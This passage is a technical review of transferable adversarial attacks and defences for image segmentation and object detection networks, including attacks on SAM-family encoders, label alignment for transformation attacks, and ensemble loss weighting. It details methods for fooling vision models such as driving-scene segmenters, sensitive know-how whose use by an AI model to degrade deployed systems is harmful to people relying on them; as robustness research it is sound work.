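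Xiao and colleagues also used the fragility of perturbations as a defence. A segmentation network normally gives a pixel the same label whether it sees the whole image or a large part of it. A perturbation computed for the whole image often works differently on separate parts. Their detector checks for this:

1. Cut two patches of 512 by 512 pixels from the image, one shifted by 32 to 64 pixels in each direction relative to the other.
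2. Segment each patch separately.
3. Compute the mIoU between the two results in the area where the patches overlap.
4. Repeat with K random pairs and take the average.
5. Flag the image if the average is below the lowest value seen on a set of clean images.

The patches share at least three quarters of their area, so most of their context is the same. Some disagreement remains on clean images, mainly along the edges of objects.

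A simpler detector, tested for comparison, blurs the whole image and checks whether the labels change. The next table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC) for both detectors, in per cent, with DRN on the driving dataset BDD100K. AUC is the chance that a random attacked image looks less consistent than a random clean one, so 50% is no better than guessing. The attacks were designed to make DRN label every image as a road without cars. In the last two columns, the attacker knows about the detector and adapts to it.

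| Detector | DAG | Houdini | DAG, adapted | Houdini, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur, standard deviation 5 | 100 | 100 | 8 | 0 |
| Patches, 1 pair | 98 | 99 | 89 | 89 |
| Patches, 5 pairs | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Patches, 50 pairs | 100 | 100 | 99 | 99 |

Both detectors work against an attacker who doesn't expect them. An attack adapted to the blur detector defeats it completely, reducing its score to 0%, which means that every attacked image looks more consistent than every clean one. Against the patch detector, the attacker draws K random patches at every step and attacks them together with the whole image, but this hardly helps. Xiao and colleagues suggest there are too many possible patches to cover.

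Using five pairs requires segmenting ten more patches, which together have about 1.25 times as many pixels as a Cityscapes image. Using fifty pairs raises this to 12.5 times, with no gain in this table.

The adapted attack ran for at most about 300 steps and always aimed to produce a chosen label map. Later attacks, such as dynamic scaling and SegTrans, compute perturbations on resized or partly hidden images, which might make the perturbations more stable from patch to patch. The experiments on these two attacks did not include this detector, so its near-perfect scores may not carry over to them.

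### Dynamic scaling

Segmentation results depend on the size of the input. A filter or pooling region covers a certain number of pixels, so a car that fills it at one image size may take up only half of it at another. Gu and colleagues argue that networks handle object sizes differently, and that a perturbation tuned to one network at one size therefore misses others. Their remedy, dynamic scaling, changes the size at every step of the attack. It draws a ratio between 0.5 and 1.5, resizes both the image and its label map by that ratio, and raises the loss

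L = mean over pixels of CE( f(ψ(x′)), ψ(y) )

where ψ is the resizing, y the true label map and CE the cross-entropy. The gradient passes back through the resizing to the original pixels, and the next step draws a new ratio. The label map has to change size with the image so that each pixel is still compared with its own label.

Perturbations can fail when the image is at a different scale, even against the surrogate network used to generate them. The next table gives the surrogate's mIoU on VOC, in per cent, for perturbed images at three sizes.

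| Surrogate | Attack | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN, VGG-16 | Fixed size | 50.74 | 10.67 | 0.97 |
| FCN, VGG-16 | Dynamic scaling | 10.40 | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| PSPNet, ResNet-50 | Fixed size | 64.0 | 56.11 | 2.17 |
| PSPNet, ResNet-50 | Dynamic scaling | 21.85 | 2.91 | 2.07 |

Shrinking the image by a quarter brought PSPNet back from 2.17% to 56.11%. The recovery may come from the change in size or from a weaker perturbation, since shrinking an image also weakens the perturbation. The test sizes all lie within the range that dynamic scaling used, so the table doesn't show how the attack performs outside it.

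The improvement carries over to other networks. These are VOC scores in mIoU (%):

| Surrogate | Target | Clean | Fixed size | Dynamic scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN, VGG-16 | PSPNet, ResNet-50 | 78.55 | 29.79 | 12.21 |
| FCN, VGG-16 | DeepLabV3, ResNet-101 | 80.55 | 41.19 | 23.70 |
| PSPNet, ResNet-50 | FCN, VGG-16 | 69.10 | 44.17 | 19.95 |
| PSPNet, ResNet-50 | PSPNet, ResNet-101 | 79.11 | 37.06 | 16.10 |
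| DeepLabV3, ResNet-50 | FCN, VGG-16 | 69.10 | 26.19 | 19.63 |

On Cityscapes, dynamic scaling lowered PSPNet's score under attack from the FCN from 17.95% to 3.72%.

Dynamic scaling ran for 1,000 steps. The fixed-size attack also ran for 1,000 on the FCN, but for only five on the networks with ResNet backbones. Gu and colleagues chose five because the fixed-size attack transferred best at that number and got worse with more steps, so the comparison is fairer than it looks. The gain from dynamic scaling was just as clear with the FCN as the surrogate, where both attacks ran for the same number of steps. However, Gu and colleagues don't report the size of the finished perturbations, and a five-step attack may use less of its perturbation budget.

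The exact range of sizes seems to matter little. Ratios between 0.9 and 1.1 already gave a large improvement, and widening the range beyond 0.5 to 1.5 had little further effect. The attack transferred well after 200 steps.

Adversarial training, which adds perturbed images to the training data, prevented most of the damage. An adversarially trained PSPNet scored 73.46% on clean images and 66.89% on images with perturbations from the FCN. A similarly trained DeepLabV3 fell from 71.42% to 58.99%. Dynamic scaling beat the fixed-size attack by less than two points on both models.

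### TranSegPGD

Jia, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *TranSegPGD*, left the image alone and changed the weights of the pixels in the loss. The first stage of their attack weights the pixels much as SegPGD does. The second stage asks how far each pixel's output has moved from its clean output, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence

D = Σⱼ pⱼ · log(pⱼ / qⱼ)

where pⱼ and qⱼ are the probabilities of class j on the perturbed and on the clean image. Pixels with an above-average D get the weight 1 − β and the others get β, with the aim of giving the first group more weight.

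Two pixels might both start with clean probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, where the first class is the true one. After some steps, one has moved to 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10, and the other to 0.02, 0.97 and 0.01, so both are now misclassified. Their divergences are 1.2 and 2.8, so if these were the only pixels, the second would get the larger weight, whereas SegPGD and CosPGD do the opposite.

Jia and colleagues take the idea from work on classifiers, where perturbed images far from the clean distribution seem to transfer better. They apply it to single pixels without checking that high-divergence pixels transfer more often, and the published scores only measure the attack as a whole.

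It is also unclear how often the second stage runs. The printed algorithm uses the first loss whenever at least one pixel is misclassified, which is nearly always the case. The text instead suggests that the second stage starts once every pixel is misclassified. In that case, a few pixels that stay correctly classified could delay it for most of the attack's 20 steps.

The gains over SegPGD are small. With a budget of 8 on VOC, the attack lowered the targets' mIoU by at most 2.3 points more. The next table separates the two stages. The surrogate is a PSPNet with a ResNet-50 backbone, and scores are mIoU (%).

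| Stages used | PSPNet, ResNet-50 (surrogate) | PSPNet, ResNet-101 | DeepLabV3, ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (PGD) | 4.60 | 36.91 | 38.59 |
| First only | 2.80 | 36.38 | 38.03 |
| Second only | 3.93 | 36.15 | 37.22 |
| Both | 1.55 | 34.57 | 36.74 |

Jia and colleagues write that the second stage alone improves transfer "a lot", but it lowers the two target scores by only 0.8 and 1.4 points. Momentum has a larger effect. MI-FGSM alone, using the same surrogate, left the PSPNet with ResNet-101 at 29.71%, and adding TranSegPGD lowered the score to 26.42%.

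The paper doesn't compare TranSegPGD with dynamic scaling, but a rough comparison is possible. The clean scores of all four networks match those in the 2021 study to two decimal places, so the networks are probably the same. PGD and the fixed-size attack also give similar results for the pair of PSPNets, at 36.91% and 37.06%. Dynamic scaling left that target at 16.10%, compared with 34.57% for TranSegPGD. Dynamic scaling used 50 times as many steps, but extra steps made the fixed-size attack transfer worse from this surrogate. Resizing the image therefore appears to help far more than choosing which pixels to weight.

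SegPGD itself transferred slightly better than PGD in all these tests, but He and colleagues found it worse in all 12 of theirs. They used ten steps instead of 20, which may partly explain the difference.

### SegTrans

SegTrans, which Song and colleagues designed to break up context, hides most of the image from the surrogate. It divides the image into a grid of 16 cells, keeps one randomly placed square of 32 by 32 pixels in each, and sets everything else to zero. Each iteration uses five of these masked copies, each with different squares, and the sum of their losses is used to update the perturbation. The name of this second part, "semantic remapping", is a little misleading because the squares stay in their original positions.

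In a VOC photograph of 500 by 375 pixels, one copy shows less than 9% of the image. If a rider falls outside the squares, the surrogate can't use the rider to recognise the bicycle. The perturbation then has to disrupt each small region without relying on the rest. The printed loss also compares the output with the true labels everywhere, including the black areas, so the errors a square causes around it count as well as those inside it.

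Song and colleagues tested four networks (FCN, PSPNet, DeepLabV1 and DeepLabV3+), each with MobileNet, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 backbones, on the validation images of VOC and Cityscapes. The attack ran for ten iterations with a perturbation budget of 8. Each of the 12 models served as both surrogate and target, giving 288 combinations across the two datasets, 24 of which are white-box.

The "attack success rate" reported for SegTrans is the clean mIoU minus the mIoU after the attack, so its average gain of 8.55% means 8.55 mIoU points, not 8.55% more images attacked successfully. That gain is over EBAD, an attack that combines several surrogates, and is averaged over only 12 combinations of surrogate, target and dataset. Compared with the best baseline for each combination, SegTrans gains 7.0 points on average, with individual gains from 0.4 to 14.4.

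The table shows the published results averaged over those 12 combinations. The last column is the root-mean-square change per pixel value, calculated from the published signal-to-noise ratios. A-FGSM weights pixels by the network's uncertainty.

| Attack | Mean drop in mIoU (points) | Root-mean-square change, out of 255 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 29.8 | 3.3 |
| SegPGD | 31.5 | 3.3 |
| TranSegPGD | 32.4 | 3.3 |
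| CosPGD | 32.8 | 3.2 |
| Dynamic scaling | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| A-FGSM | 40.5 | 6.4 |
| MI-FGSM | 41.8 | 6.3 |
| EBAD | 43.0 | 3.3 |
| SegTrans | 51.6 | 7.6 |

SegTrans uses nearly all of the perturbation budget at nearly every pixel, and its perturbations are more than twice as large as EBAD's. Song and colleagues mention the lower image quality and call the result a good balance. MI-FGSM is a fairer comparison because SegTrans's perturbations are only a fifth larger, and SegTrans still beats it by almost ten points. Gaussian noise lowered the score by only 2.53 points, though the strength of that noise isn't stated.

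The comparison puts dynamic scaling at a greater disadvantage. Song and colleagues gave every attack the same settings, with ten iterations as the default, while the original paper used 1,000. Three of the VOC figures they report for dynamic scaling are also identical to those for A-FGSM, so at least one of the two rows probably contains a copying error. Dynamic scaling's original results look much stronger. In transfer from a PSPNet with ResNet-50 to one with ResNet-101 on VOC, it left an mIoU of 16.10%, compared with 17.13% for SegTrans, with almost the same perturbation budget and similar clean scores. SegTrans seems to do about the same damage in far fewer steps.

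In Song and colleagues' timings, the attack processes 18% fewer images per second than PGD on VOC and 23% fewer on Cityscapes, although they state that its speed is within 6% of PGD's. It is still about twice as fast as EBAD.

Some evidence suggests that the attack works because it removes context. Transfer fell when the squares grew beyond 32 pixels and so kept more of the scene, and attacks succeeded more often on images without a background. But larger squares also make the five copies more alike, which could explain the drop in transfer instead. A test that hides the same share of the image while keeping related objects together would separate the two explanations.

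Adversarial training reduced the damage more than Song and colleagues suggest. They describe the effect as slight because the defended DeepLabV3+ stayed below 40% mIoU, but the same attack left the undefended model at 13% to 18%.

### One encoder behind many models

Unlike the networks above, which assign classes from a fixed list, the Segment Anything Model (SAM) outlines whatever the user marks with a prompt, such as a point or a box. A large transformer encodes the image, a small network encodes the prompt, and a light decoder turns both encodings into a mask. The image features don't depend on the prompt, so an attacker who pushes them far from their clean values can spoil the masks for many prompts at once.

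Models built on SAM reuse its encoder, because training one of that size is expensive. Developers adapt it to shadows, medical scans or road maps and train only a new decoder or small additions. Some retrain all the weights, but they start from SAM's. A perturbation that disrupts the public encoder therefore reaches all these models. Such attacks are only partly black-box, because the attacker has the original weights of the target's largest component.

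Qin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures*, measured the effect on several downstream models. Their attack, VeSCA, doesn't look for a single perturbed image. It looks for a region of them:

1. Change the image so that its features move away from their clean values and towards the average features of 40 images from SAM's training data.
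2. Make four versions of the result by rotating small patches and rearranging them.
3. From each version, add further corner points one at a time until there are four, choosing them so that images between the corners also have badly disrupted features and the region is as large as possible.
4. Pick a random image from one of the four regions.

The reasoning is that a perturbation inside a large harmful region should be more likely than an isolated one to remain effective despite small differences between encoders. The table shows the results with a budget of 10. In the first row, a higher error rate means more damage, while in the other rows, a lower score means more damage.

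| Downstream task | Score | Clean | MI-FGSM | Best earlier attack | VeSCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadows | Balanced error rate (%) | 1.0 | 3.0 | 12.0 | 13.2 |
| Camouflaged objects (CAMO dataset) | Structural similarity | 0.847 | 0.372 | 0.331 | 0.316 |
| Road maps from satellite images | Recall (%) | 67.9 | 34.1 | 23.0 | 20.0 |
| Objects named in text (Grounded SAM) | mAP (%) | 51.3 | 42.1 | 32.3 | 28.9 |

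Even MI-FGSM on the encoder halved the road model's recall. Attacking all of SAM, including its decoder, transferred worse and left recall at 47.1%. This fits Ding and colleagues' argument for attacking a detector's backbone instead of its output. The damage varies a lot by task. The shadow model makes 13 times as many errors as before but still labels about 87% of pixels correctly, averaged over shadow and background.

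Qin and colleagues advertise a 12.7% improvement over earlier attacks. This is the relative gain in the road task, where recall fell from 23.0% to 20.0%, and it is the largest of seven such gains, which go as low as 1.2%. Most of VeSCA's advantage over a simpler version seems to come from its starting point. In the shadow task, pulling the features towards SAM's training data raised the error rate from about 6% to 11.5%, and rearranging the patches raised it to 13.2%.

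### SAM2 and SAM3

SAM2 extends SAM to video and keeps a memory of earlier frames. This memory can repair a mask when a perturbation corrupts a single frame, so attacks designed for SAM work poorly on SAM2. UAP-SAM2, an attack designed for SAM2, uses one universal perturbation for all frames and disrupts the consistency between them.

SAM3 accepts a short noun phrase, such as "red car", and outlines every matching object. It first estimates whether the concept appears in the image at all. The score of each candidate mask is

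s = P(candidate matches) · P(concept is present)

and SAM3 drops masks that score below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a mask with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.95 scores 0.86 and stays. If an attack lowers the second probability to 0.50, the score falls to 0.45 and the mask disappears. The second factor is the same for every candidate, so lowering it could remove all of them.

*Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation* (Wang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) builds an attack around this score. The attack computes one perturbation from 100 training images and adds it unchanged to every test image. Its loss lowers the candidate scores, shrinks and displaces the masks, and pushes the image features away from their clean values. With a budget of 8, the attack cut mask average precision from 59.43% to 18.73% over five datasets.

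The presence estimate was hard to attack by itself. Targeting it alone left precision at 57.34%, and targeting the match probability alone left it at 37.45%. The full effect required targeting both. The loss term on image features contributed most, which again suggests that the attack works mainly through the encoder.

Wang and colleagues also compared their attack with others designed for SAM and SAM2, recomputing every perturbation on SAM3. DarkSAM left precision at 59.52%, no lower than on clean images, and UAP-SAM2 left it at 56.82%. GRAT, from work on SAM's downstream models, lowered it to 21.76%. The comparison shows which losses suit SAM3 but does not test whether perturbations made on older SAM models transfer to it.

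In the reported experiments, the perturbation computed on SAM3 transfers to the newer SAM3.1 without further optimisation. It also works on SAM3's video mode.

In *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) aimed to find one perturbation that works for text, point and box prompts. At each stage, their attack searches for the prompts for which the current perturbation works least well, for instance by trying synonyms of a phrase or enlarging a box, and then optimises the perturbation against those prompts. The table gives mIoU (%) on single images. The text results come from SAM3's own dataset, SA-Co, and the box results from a set of YouTube videos. E-SAM3 is a variant of SAM3.

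| Prompt | Image | SAM3 | SAM3.1 | E-SAM3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Clean | 87.54 | 72.65 | 75.06 |
| Text | Perturbed | 0.07 | 0.61 | 11.19 |
| Box | Clean | 88.19 | 87.48 | 71.04 |
| Box | Perturbed | 4.18 | 12.61 | 59.43 |

Box prompts are harder to defeat, presumably because a box already gives the model the object's location. The SAM3.1 and E-SAM3 columns may not measure transfer, because Zhou and colleagues define the attacked network as SAM3 or one of its variants and may have computed a separate perturbation for each. If the perturbation did come from SAM3, it transferred much better to SAM3.1, which lost most of its score under box prompts, than to E-SAM3, which lost only a sixth.

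### From one family to unrelated networks

Transfer from SAM3 to SAM3.1, or from SAM to a road-mapping model, is little evidence of transfer to networks outside the family. In the downstream tests by Qin and colleagues, every target contained SAM's encoder or a retrained version of it. In the 2018 experiment, the networks shared a design but had different weights, and the chosen label map did not transfer. This suggests that shared weights may help transfer more than a shared architecture, though the comparison is loose because the 2018 attack was targeted.

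The results for MI-FGSM combined with TranSegPGD show more clearly what happens as the networks become less closely related. The surrogate is again the PSPNet with a ResNet-50 backbone, and the scores are mIoU (%) on VOC. Segformer and Segmenter are transformers.

| Target | Clean | Perturbed | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3, ResNet-50 | 78.17 | 2.62 | 97% |
| PSPNet, ResNet-101 | 79.11 | 26.42 | 67% |
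| FCN, VGG-16 | 69.10 | 34.62 | 50% |
| Segformer | 77.19 | 42.60 | 45% |
| Segmenter | 78.50 | 53.76 | 32% |

The network with the same type of backbone loses most of its score, while the transformers keep more than half of theirs. Jia and colleagues also tested perturbations from this PSPNet on SAM, and adding TranSegPGD to the baseline attacks lowered SAM's mIoU further. An attacker can therefore degrade SAM's segmentation somewhat without access to its weights. But the very low scores in this section mostly come from targets that share a backbone or an encoder with the surrogate, and an attacker can't count on this similarity when the target network is unknown.

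## Why image transformations must also move the labels

Dynamic scaling resizes the label map whenever it resizes the image. Classification attacks don't need this step, so it is easy to leave out when adapting them to segmentation or detection. In a March 2026 preprint, Liang and Pun show that leaving it out can ruin an attack, even on its own surrogate model. Their spatial alignment framework (SAF) fixes this by applying the image's transformation to the labels as well.

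### The usual update and the corrected one

At each step, a transformation attack makes N altered copies of the current image xₜ and averages their gradients:

ḡ = (1/N) Σᵢ ∇L( f(Tᵢ(xₜ)), y )

Tᵢ is the random transformation that produces copy i, f is the surrogate model, and y is the true label. The average gradient then replaces the single gradient in an update such as MI-FGSM.

Some transformations, such as changing the brightness or adding noise, leave everything in its place, while others shuffle, rotate or resize the content. A class label stays correct under both kinds because an object's position does not affect the classification result, as Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) write in *Leveraging Spatial Invariance to Boost Adversarial Transferability*. This holds fairly well even for drastic changes. In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Block Shuffle and Rotation*, Wang, He and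 colleagues (2023) cut images into four blocks, shuffled them and rotated each one, and the Inception-v3 classifier still recognised about 86.8% of the results.

A label map or a box describes particular positions, so it becomes wrong when the content moves. SAF corrects the update by transforming y too:

ḡ = (1/N) Σᵢ ∇L( f(Tᵢ(xₜ)), Tᵢ(y) )

Only the spatial part of Tᵢ applies to the labels, because darkening a car, for example, doesn't change its label. In both versions, the gradient passes back through Tᵢ to the original pixels. The error in the usual version occurs earlier, when it compares the surrogate's output with labels for different content.

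Shuffling an image without its labels can do a lot of harm. For example, suppose a shuffle moves a piece of road to a place labelled as car, and the network correctly gives a pixel there probabilities of 0.98 for road, 0.01 for car and 0.01 for building. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to each class score is the class's probability, with 1 subtracted for the labelled class, here car.

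| Label used for the pixel | Road score | Car score | Building score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car (label not moved) | +0.98 | −0.99 | +0.01 |
| Road (label moved) | −0.02 | +0.01 | +0.01 |

An untargeted attack raises the loss, so it pushes each score in the direction of the gradient's sign. If the label hasn't moved with the image, the attack raises the road score, which strengthens the correct answer. The gradient is also about 50 times as large as with the right label, so a few mislabelled pixels can outweigh many correctly labelled ones.

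Some pixels still match their unmoved labels after a transformation because they land on a region of their own class. In a street scene, road pixels often land where there was already road, which may be why an untargeted attack with unmoved labels still causes some errors.

### A shuffle with four blocks

Suppose a 400 by 400 pixel image is cut into four blocks of 200 by 200, and the shuffle swaps the top-left block with the bottom-right and the top-right with the bottom-left. A dog in the top-left block has a bounding box that runs from 40 to 140 pixels horizontally and from 60 to 160 vertically.

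In the shuffled copy, the dog is in the bottom-right block, and its box should run from 240 to 340 and from 260 to 360. The old box does not overlap the new one, so their IoU is zero. An attack that keeps the old box pushes the detector to miss a dog in a patch that may contain only grass. The real dog then counts as background in the loss, so raising the loss encourages the detector to find it.

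Now suppose the dog stands further to the right, in a box from 120 to 260 horizontally and from 40 to 140 vertically. The edge between the two upper blocks cuts this box at 200. After the shuffle, the dog's left part lies against the right edge of the image, and its right part lies against the left edge:

| Part of the dog | Horizontal range before | Horizontal range after | Vertical range after | Area in pixels |
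|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 120–200 | 320–400 | 240–340 | 8,000 |
| Right | 200–260 | 0–60 | 240–340 | 6,000 |

No single box fits both parts of the dog well. The smallest box around them is 400 pixels wide, and the original box's content fills only 35% of it. Two separate boxes fit the pixels, but the detector then has to recognise part of a dog in each. Dropping the smaller box avoids one doubtful label but treats that part of the dog as background.

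Rotation causes a milder version of the same problem, because detectors use upright boxes. If a box of 100 by 100 pixels turns by 24 degrees, the smallest upright box around it measures 132 by 132. A ball that filled the original box still fits in a 100 by 100 box, so the new box has an IoU of only 0.57 with the ideal one. Label maps have neither problem, since each pixel's class moves with it. Rotation does leave black gaps that have no true class, but an attack can exclude them from the loss.

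### Four attacks with and without the correction

Liang and Pun tested four attacks, three of which other researchers had developed for classifiers. *Structure Invariant Transformation for better Adversarial Transferability* (Wang, Zhang and Zhang, 2023) describes two of these, DEM and SIA. DEM extends DIM's random resizing by averaging over several copies, with resize ratios from 1.14 to 1.66. SIA, which that paper introduced, divides the image into nine blocks and randomly transforms each one, for example by changing its brightness or rotating it 180 degrees, but keeps the blocks in place. BSR, described above, shuffles four blocks and rotates them by up to 24 degrees. SIA and BSR each average over 20 copies. The fourth attack, I-C, which Liang and Pun developed earlier, combines "in-place and cross-pixel augmentations".

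Classification research had moved towards such large changes because, as Wang, Zhang and Zhang found, attacks transferred better when their transformed copies looked less like the original image. TIM, which altered the images least, had a success rate of 57.4% on Inception-v3, while Admix, which altered them most, reached 83.6%. For a detector or segmentation network, larger spatial changes also misplace more labels.

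The experiments used a perturbation budget of 10 and ten steps of size 1. The images came from Cityscapes, Kvasir-SEG (a dataset of outlined polyps) and COCO (5,000 images). Liang and Pun compared the official version of each attack with one that also moves the labels, so each comparison isolates the effect of moving them.

With YOLOv5-s as the surrogate, BSR reduced average mAP on COCO from 40.15 on clean images to 21.08 without alignment and 5.60 with it. The published averages cover ten detectors, including the surrogate. The table adds averages recomputed over the other nine.

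| Attack | Ten detectors, labels fixed | Ten detectors, labels moved | Nine without the surrogate, labels fixed | Nine without the surrogate, labels moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.15 | 40.15 | 40.29 | 40.29 |
| DEM | 10.82 | 3.85 | 11.80 | 4.27 |
| SIA | 12.18 | 2.85 | 13.36 | 3.16 |
| BSR | 21.08 | 5.60 | 22.19 | 6.14 |
| I-C | 27.16 | 4.81 | 27.99 | 5.26 |

Excluding the surrogate raises every score under attack by about one point or less, so the gain from moving the labels isn't a white-box effect. Moving them also helps against detectors unrelated to the surrogate. On the five detectors outside the YOLO series, the average score under BSR is 21.53 with fixed labels and 6.92 with moved labels. The score for RT-DETR, which is transformer-based and one of the five, falls from 29.15 to 10.40.

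In the white-box tests with fixed labels, the surrogate YOLOv5-s still scored 11.08 under BSR and 19.76 under I-C. Moving the labels brought both scores below 1. Wrong gradients can explain the higher scores, but overfitting can't, because an attack that overfits to its surrogate should do very well against it.

In the COCO results, BSR performs much worse with fixed labels than with moved ones. The results don't include an attack without transformations, so we can't tell whether BSR with fixed labels is also worse than computing the gradient on the untransformed image.

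The same pattern appears in segmentation. These are average mIoU scores (%), with a DeepLabV3 with a ResNet-50 backbone as the surrogate on Cityscapes and a U-Net, a common design for medical images, on Kvasir-SEG:

| Attack | Cityscapes, labels fixed | Cityscapes, labels moved | Kvasir-SEG, labels fixed | Kvasir-SEG, labels moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEM | 8.25 | 6.59 | 28.30 | 26.96 |
| SIA | 14.20 | 6.61 | 39.57 | 27.71 |
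| BSR | 39.96 | 10.14 | 63.33 | 30.14 |
| I-C | 30.29 | 14.06 | 58.00 | 35.14 |

The clean average on Kvasir-SEG is 82.07%. Excluding the surrogate, the average under BSR is 64.03% when the labels stay fixed and 31.63% when they move with the image. Moving the labels doesn't make all targets equally vulnerable. BSR with moved labels left ResUNet++ at 62.81%, down from 74.34%, while most of the other networks fell to between 20% and 26%.

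DEM gains little in segmentation, probably because resizing shifts the content only slightly. If a region of 300 by 300 pixels moves 20 pixels horizontally and 20 vertically, 87% of it overlaps its old position. For a small object of 40 by 40 pixels, the same shift leaves a 25% overlap, and the old and new boxes have an IoU of 0.14. This could explain why DEM gains much more on COCO, where many objects are small.

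Earlier results also suggest that segmentation attacks tolerate a mild mismatch between image and labels. He and colleagues' formula for DI compares the resized and padded copy with the original label map. If their code follows this formula, DI transferred better than PGD despite the misplaced labels.

Running an attack for more steps doesn't fix the mismatch between transformed images and unmoved labels. Liang and Pun varied the number of steps from 10 to 50 and the perturbation budget from 4 to 16, and moving the labels with the image helped at every setting. Most attacks were already close to their final strength after ten steps.

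Targeted attacks depend even more on alignment. In a white-box test on DeepLabV3, Liang and Pun tried to make the model output a label map of eight large blocks, using a perturbation budget of 16 and 200 steps. The attacks almost completely failed when the target map stayed fixed and worked again when it moved with the image. With BSR, for example, a fixed map with sky at the top left pushes whatever pixels the shuffle puts there towards sky. In the next copy, those same pixels may land elsewhere and be pushed towards another class, so the gradients partly cancel. Untargeted attacks suffer less from such conflicts because any wrong class will do. Liang and Pun's test doesn't show whether aligned targeted attacks transfer.

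### Why the ranking changes

In classification, I-C is usually the strongest of the four attacks, according to Liang and Pun, and SIA beats DEM. When the labels stay fixed, DEM comes first in all three tables of averages, and BSR and I-C come last. Misalignment explains most of this change in ranking, because the attacks that move content furthest leave the most labels that no longer match the image.

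But moving the labels doesn't restore the ranking of attacks seen in classification. I-C is still the weakest attack on both segmentation datasets, and DEM is still the strongest, though it leads SIA by only 0.02 points on Cityscapes. In detection, SIA does best with both surrogates, while DEM comes second with YOLOv5-s and last with YOLOv8-n. Liang and Pun leave open both the cause and which transformations suit each task.

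One possible reason is that large changes destroy context. A classifier may recognise a dog from one intact block, while a segmentation network relies more on the surroundings. If the surrogate already mislabels much of a shuffled copy, the gradient from that copy gives little information about how to break a correct prediction. One could check this by measuring the surrogate's mIoU on transformed but unperturbed images, as Wang, He and colleagues did with classification accuracy.

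The attack settings may also matter, because the number of blocks and the rotation angles were chosen for classifiers, and smaller changes may work better for dense tasks. DEM does well in segmentation, which is consistent with the success of dynamic scaling, since both rely on resizing. For detection, how an attack handles cut boxes may matter too. SIA keeps its blocks in place, so the parts of a cut object stay next to each other, which could help explain its lead.

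### JPEG compression and reduced bit depth

Liang and Pun also applied two simple defences to the finished images, JPEG compression at quality 90 and a reduction from 8 to 6 bits per colour value. Neither restored much accuracy. The table shows the average scores for BSR with moved labels.

| Dataset | No defence | JPEG, quality 90 | 6 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes (mIoU) | 10.14 | 11.19 | 10.17 |
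| Kvasir-SEG (mIoU) | 30.14 | 30.30 | 30.13 |
| COCO (mAP) | 5.60 | 6.31 | 5.63 |

Both settings are mild. Six bits leave 64 levels, about 4 apart on the 0 to 255 scale, so rounding changes a value by at most about 2, while the perturbation can change it by 10. JPEG at quality 90 removes little detail. In tests by Liao and colleagues, JPEG compression mostly removed the DAG perturbations, but those were far smaller. The new results therefore show that light processing isn't enough against a budget of 10, but not what stronger compression or adversarial training would do.

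One entry looks like a misprint. For I-C with fixed labels on COCO, reducing the bit depth appears to lower the mAP from 27.16 to 22.64, although it barely changes the scores of SIA and BSR.

### How far the finding is established

The measurements come from a single preprint, and no independent replication seems to have appeared yet. The need to move the labels hardly depends on replication, because labels that describe the wrong pixels give wrong gradients. The size of the gain is less certain, because it is measured against classification attacks used without adaptation. Gu and colleagues had already moved the label map in dynamic scaling in 2021, and the gain over a carefully adapted attack would be smaller.

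The closest related work is on detection. OSFD, the feature attack by Ding and colleagues, avoids having to move the labels by comparing feature maps instead and by keeping its rotations and enlargements small. *AugTrans* (Pandey, Mi and colleagues, 2026) uses the objects' boxes to choose the transformation. It enlarges images with large objects more than images with small ones, and sometimes rotates around an object's centre. It reduced the mAP of YOLOv5s on COCO from 32.6% to 2.06%, while T-SEA, an earlier attack whose transformations ignore the objects, reduced it to 8.6%.

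This supports the idea that transformations for detectors should account for where the objects are, but it doesn't replicate the comparison between fixed and moved labels. Pandey and colleagues also tested the attack without annotations, which matters for SAF because an attacker's own images usually have none. When they replaced the true boxes with boxes predicted by the surrogate, YOLOv5s scored 1.93%, so the attack was no weaker. An aligned attack could probably use predicted boxes as its labels too, though objects that the surrogate misses would have no label to move.

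## Combining several surrogate models and using scene context

Correctly placed labels make a surrogate's gradients useful, but the perturbation can still overfit to that one network. An attacker can reduce this risk by computing one perturbation against several surrogates at once, on the assumption that an image that fools all of them is more likely to fool an unknown network. When attacking a detector, the attacker can also change its output for several objects together, so that the false scene still makes sense.

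### Why a plain sum of detector losses fails

A targeted ensemble attack lowers a weighted sum of the surrogates' losses:

L = α₁ · L₁ + α₂ · L₂ + … + α_N · L_N

Here Lᵢ is the loss of surrogate i for the chosen wrong output, and αᵢ is its weight. Early attacks on classifiers averaged the losses, according to *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025). This is reasonable because nearly all classifiers use cross-entropy, so their losses have similar sizes.

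Detectors have no common loss. Faster R-CNN's includes terms for its region proposals, for example, which YOLOv3 doesn't have. Cai, Tan and Asif (2023), in *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction*, measured the losses of several detectors on 500 VOC images and found that YOLOv3's was nearly 60 times as large as Faster R-CNN's. In a plain sum, the attack therefore mostly follows YOLOv3. Their method, EBAD, gives each surrogate the weight

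αᵢ = (L₁ + L₂ + … + L_N) / (N · Lᵢ)

With losses of 60 and 1, the weights are 61 / (2 · 60) = 0.508 for YOLOv3 and 61 / (2 · 1) = 30.5 for Faster R-CNN, so each weighted loss is 30.5. The table also includes made-up gradients for one pixel value to show how the weighting affects the attack.

| | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 60 | 1 | 61 |
| Gradient | 6 | −0.3 | 5.7 |
| Weighted loss | 30.5 | 30.5 | 61 |
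| Weighted gradient | 3.05 | −9.15 | −6.1 |

PGD uses only the sign of the summed gradient. With equal weights, it lowers the pixel value, which helps the attack on YOLOv3 but weakens the attack on Faster R-CNN. With balanced weights, it raises the value, because the pixel affects Faster R-CNN's loss more than YOLOv3's, relative to the size of each loss.

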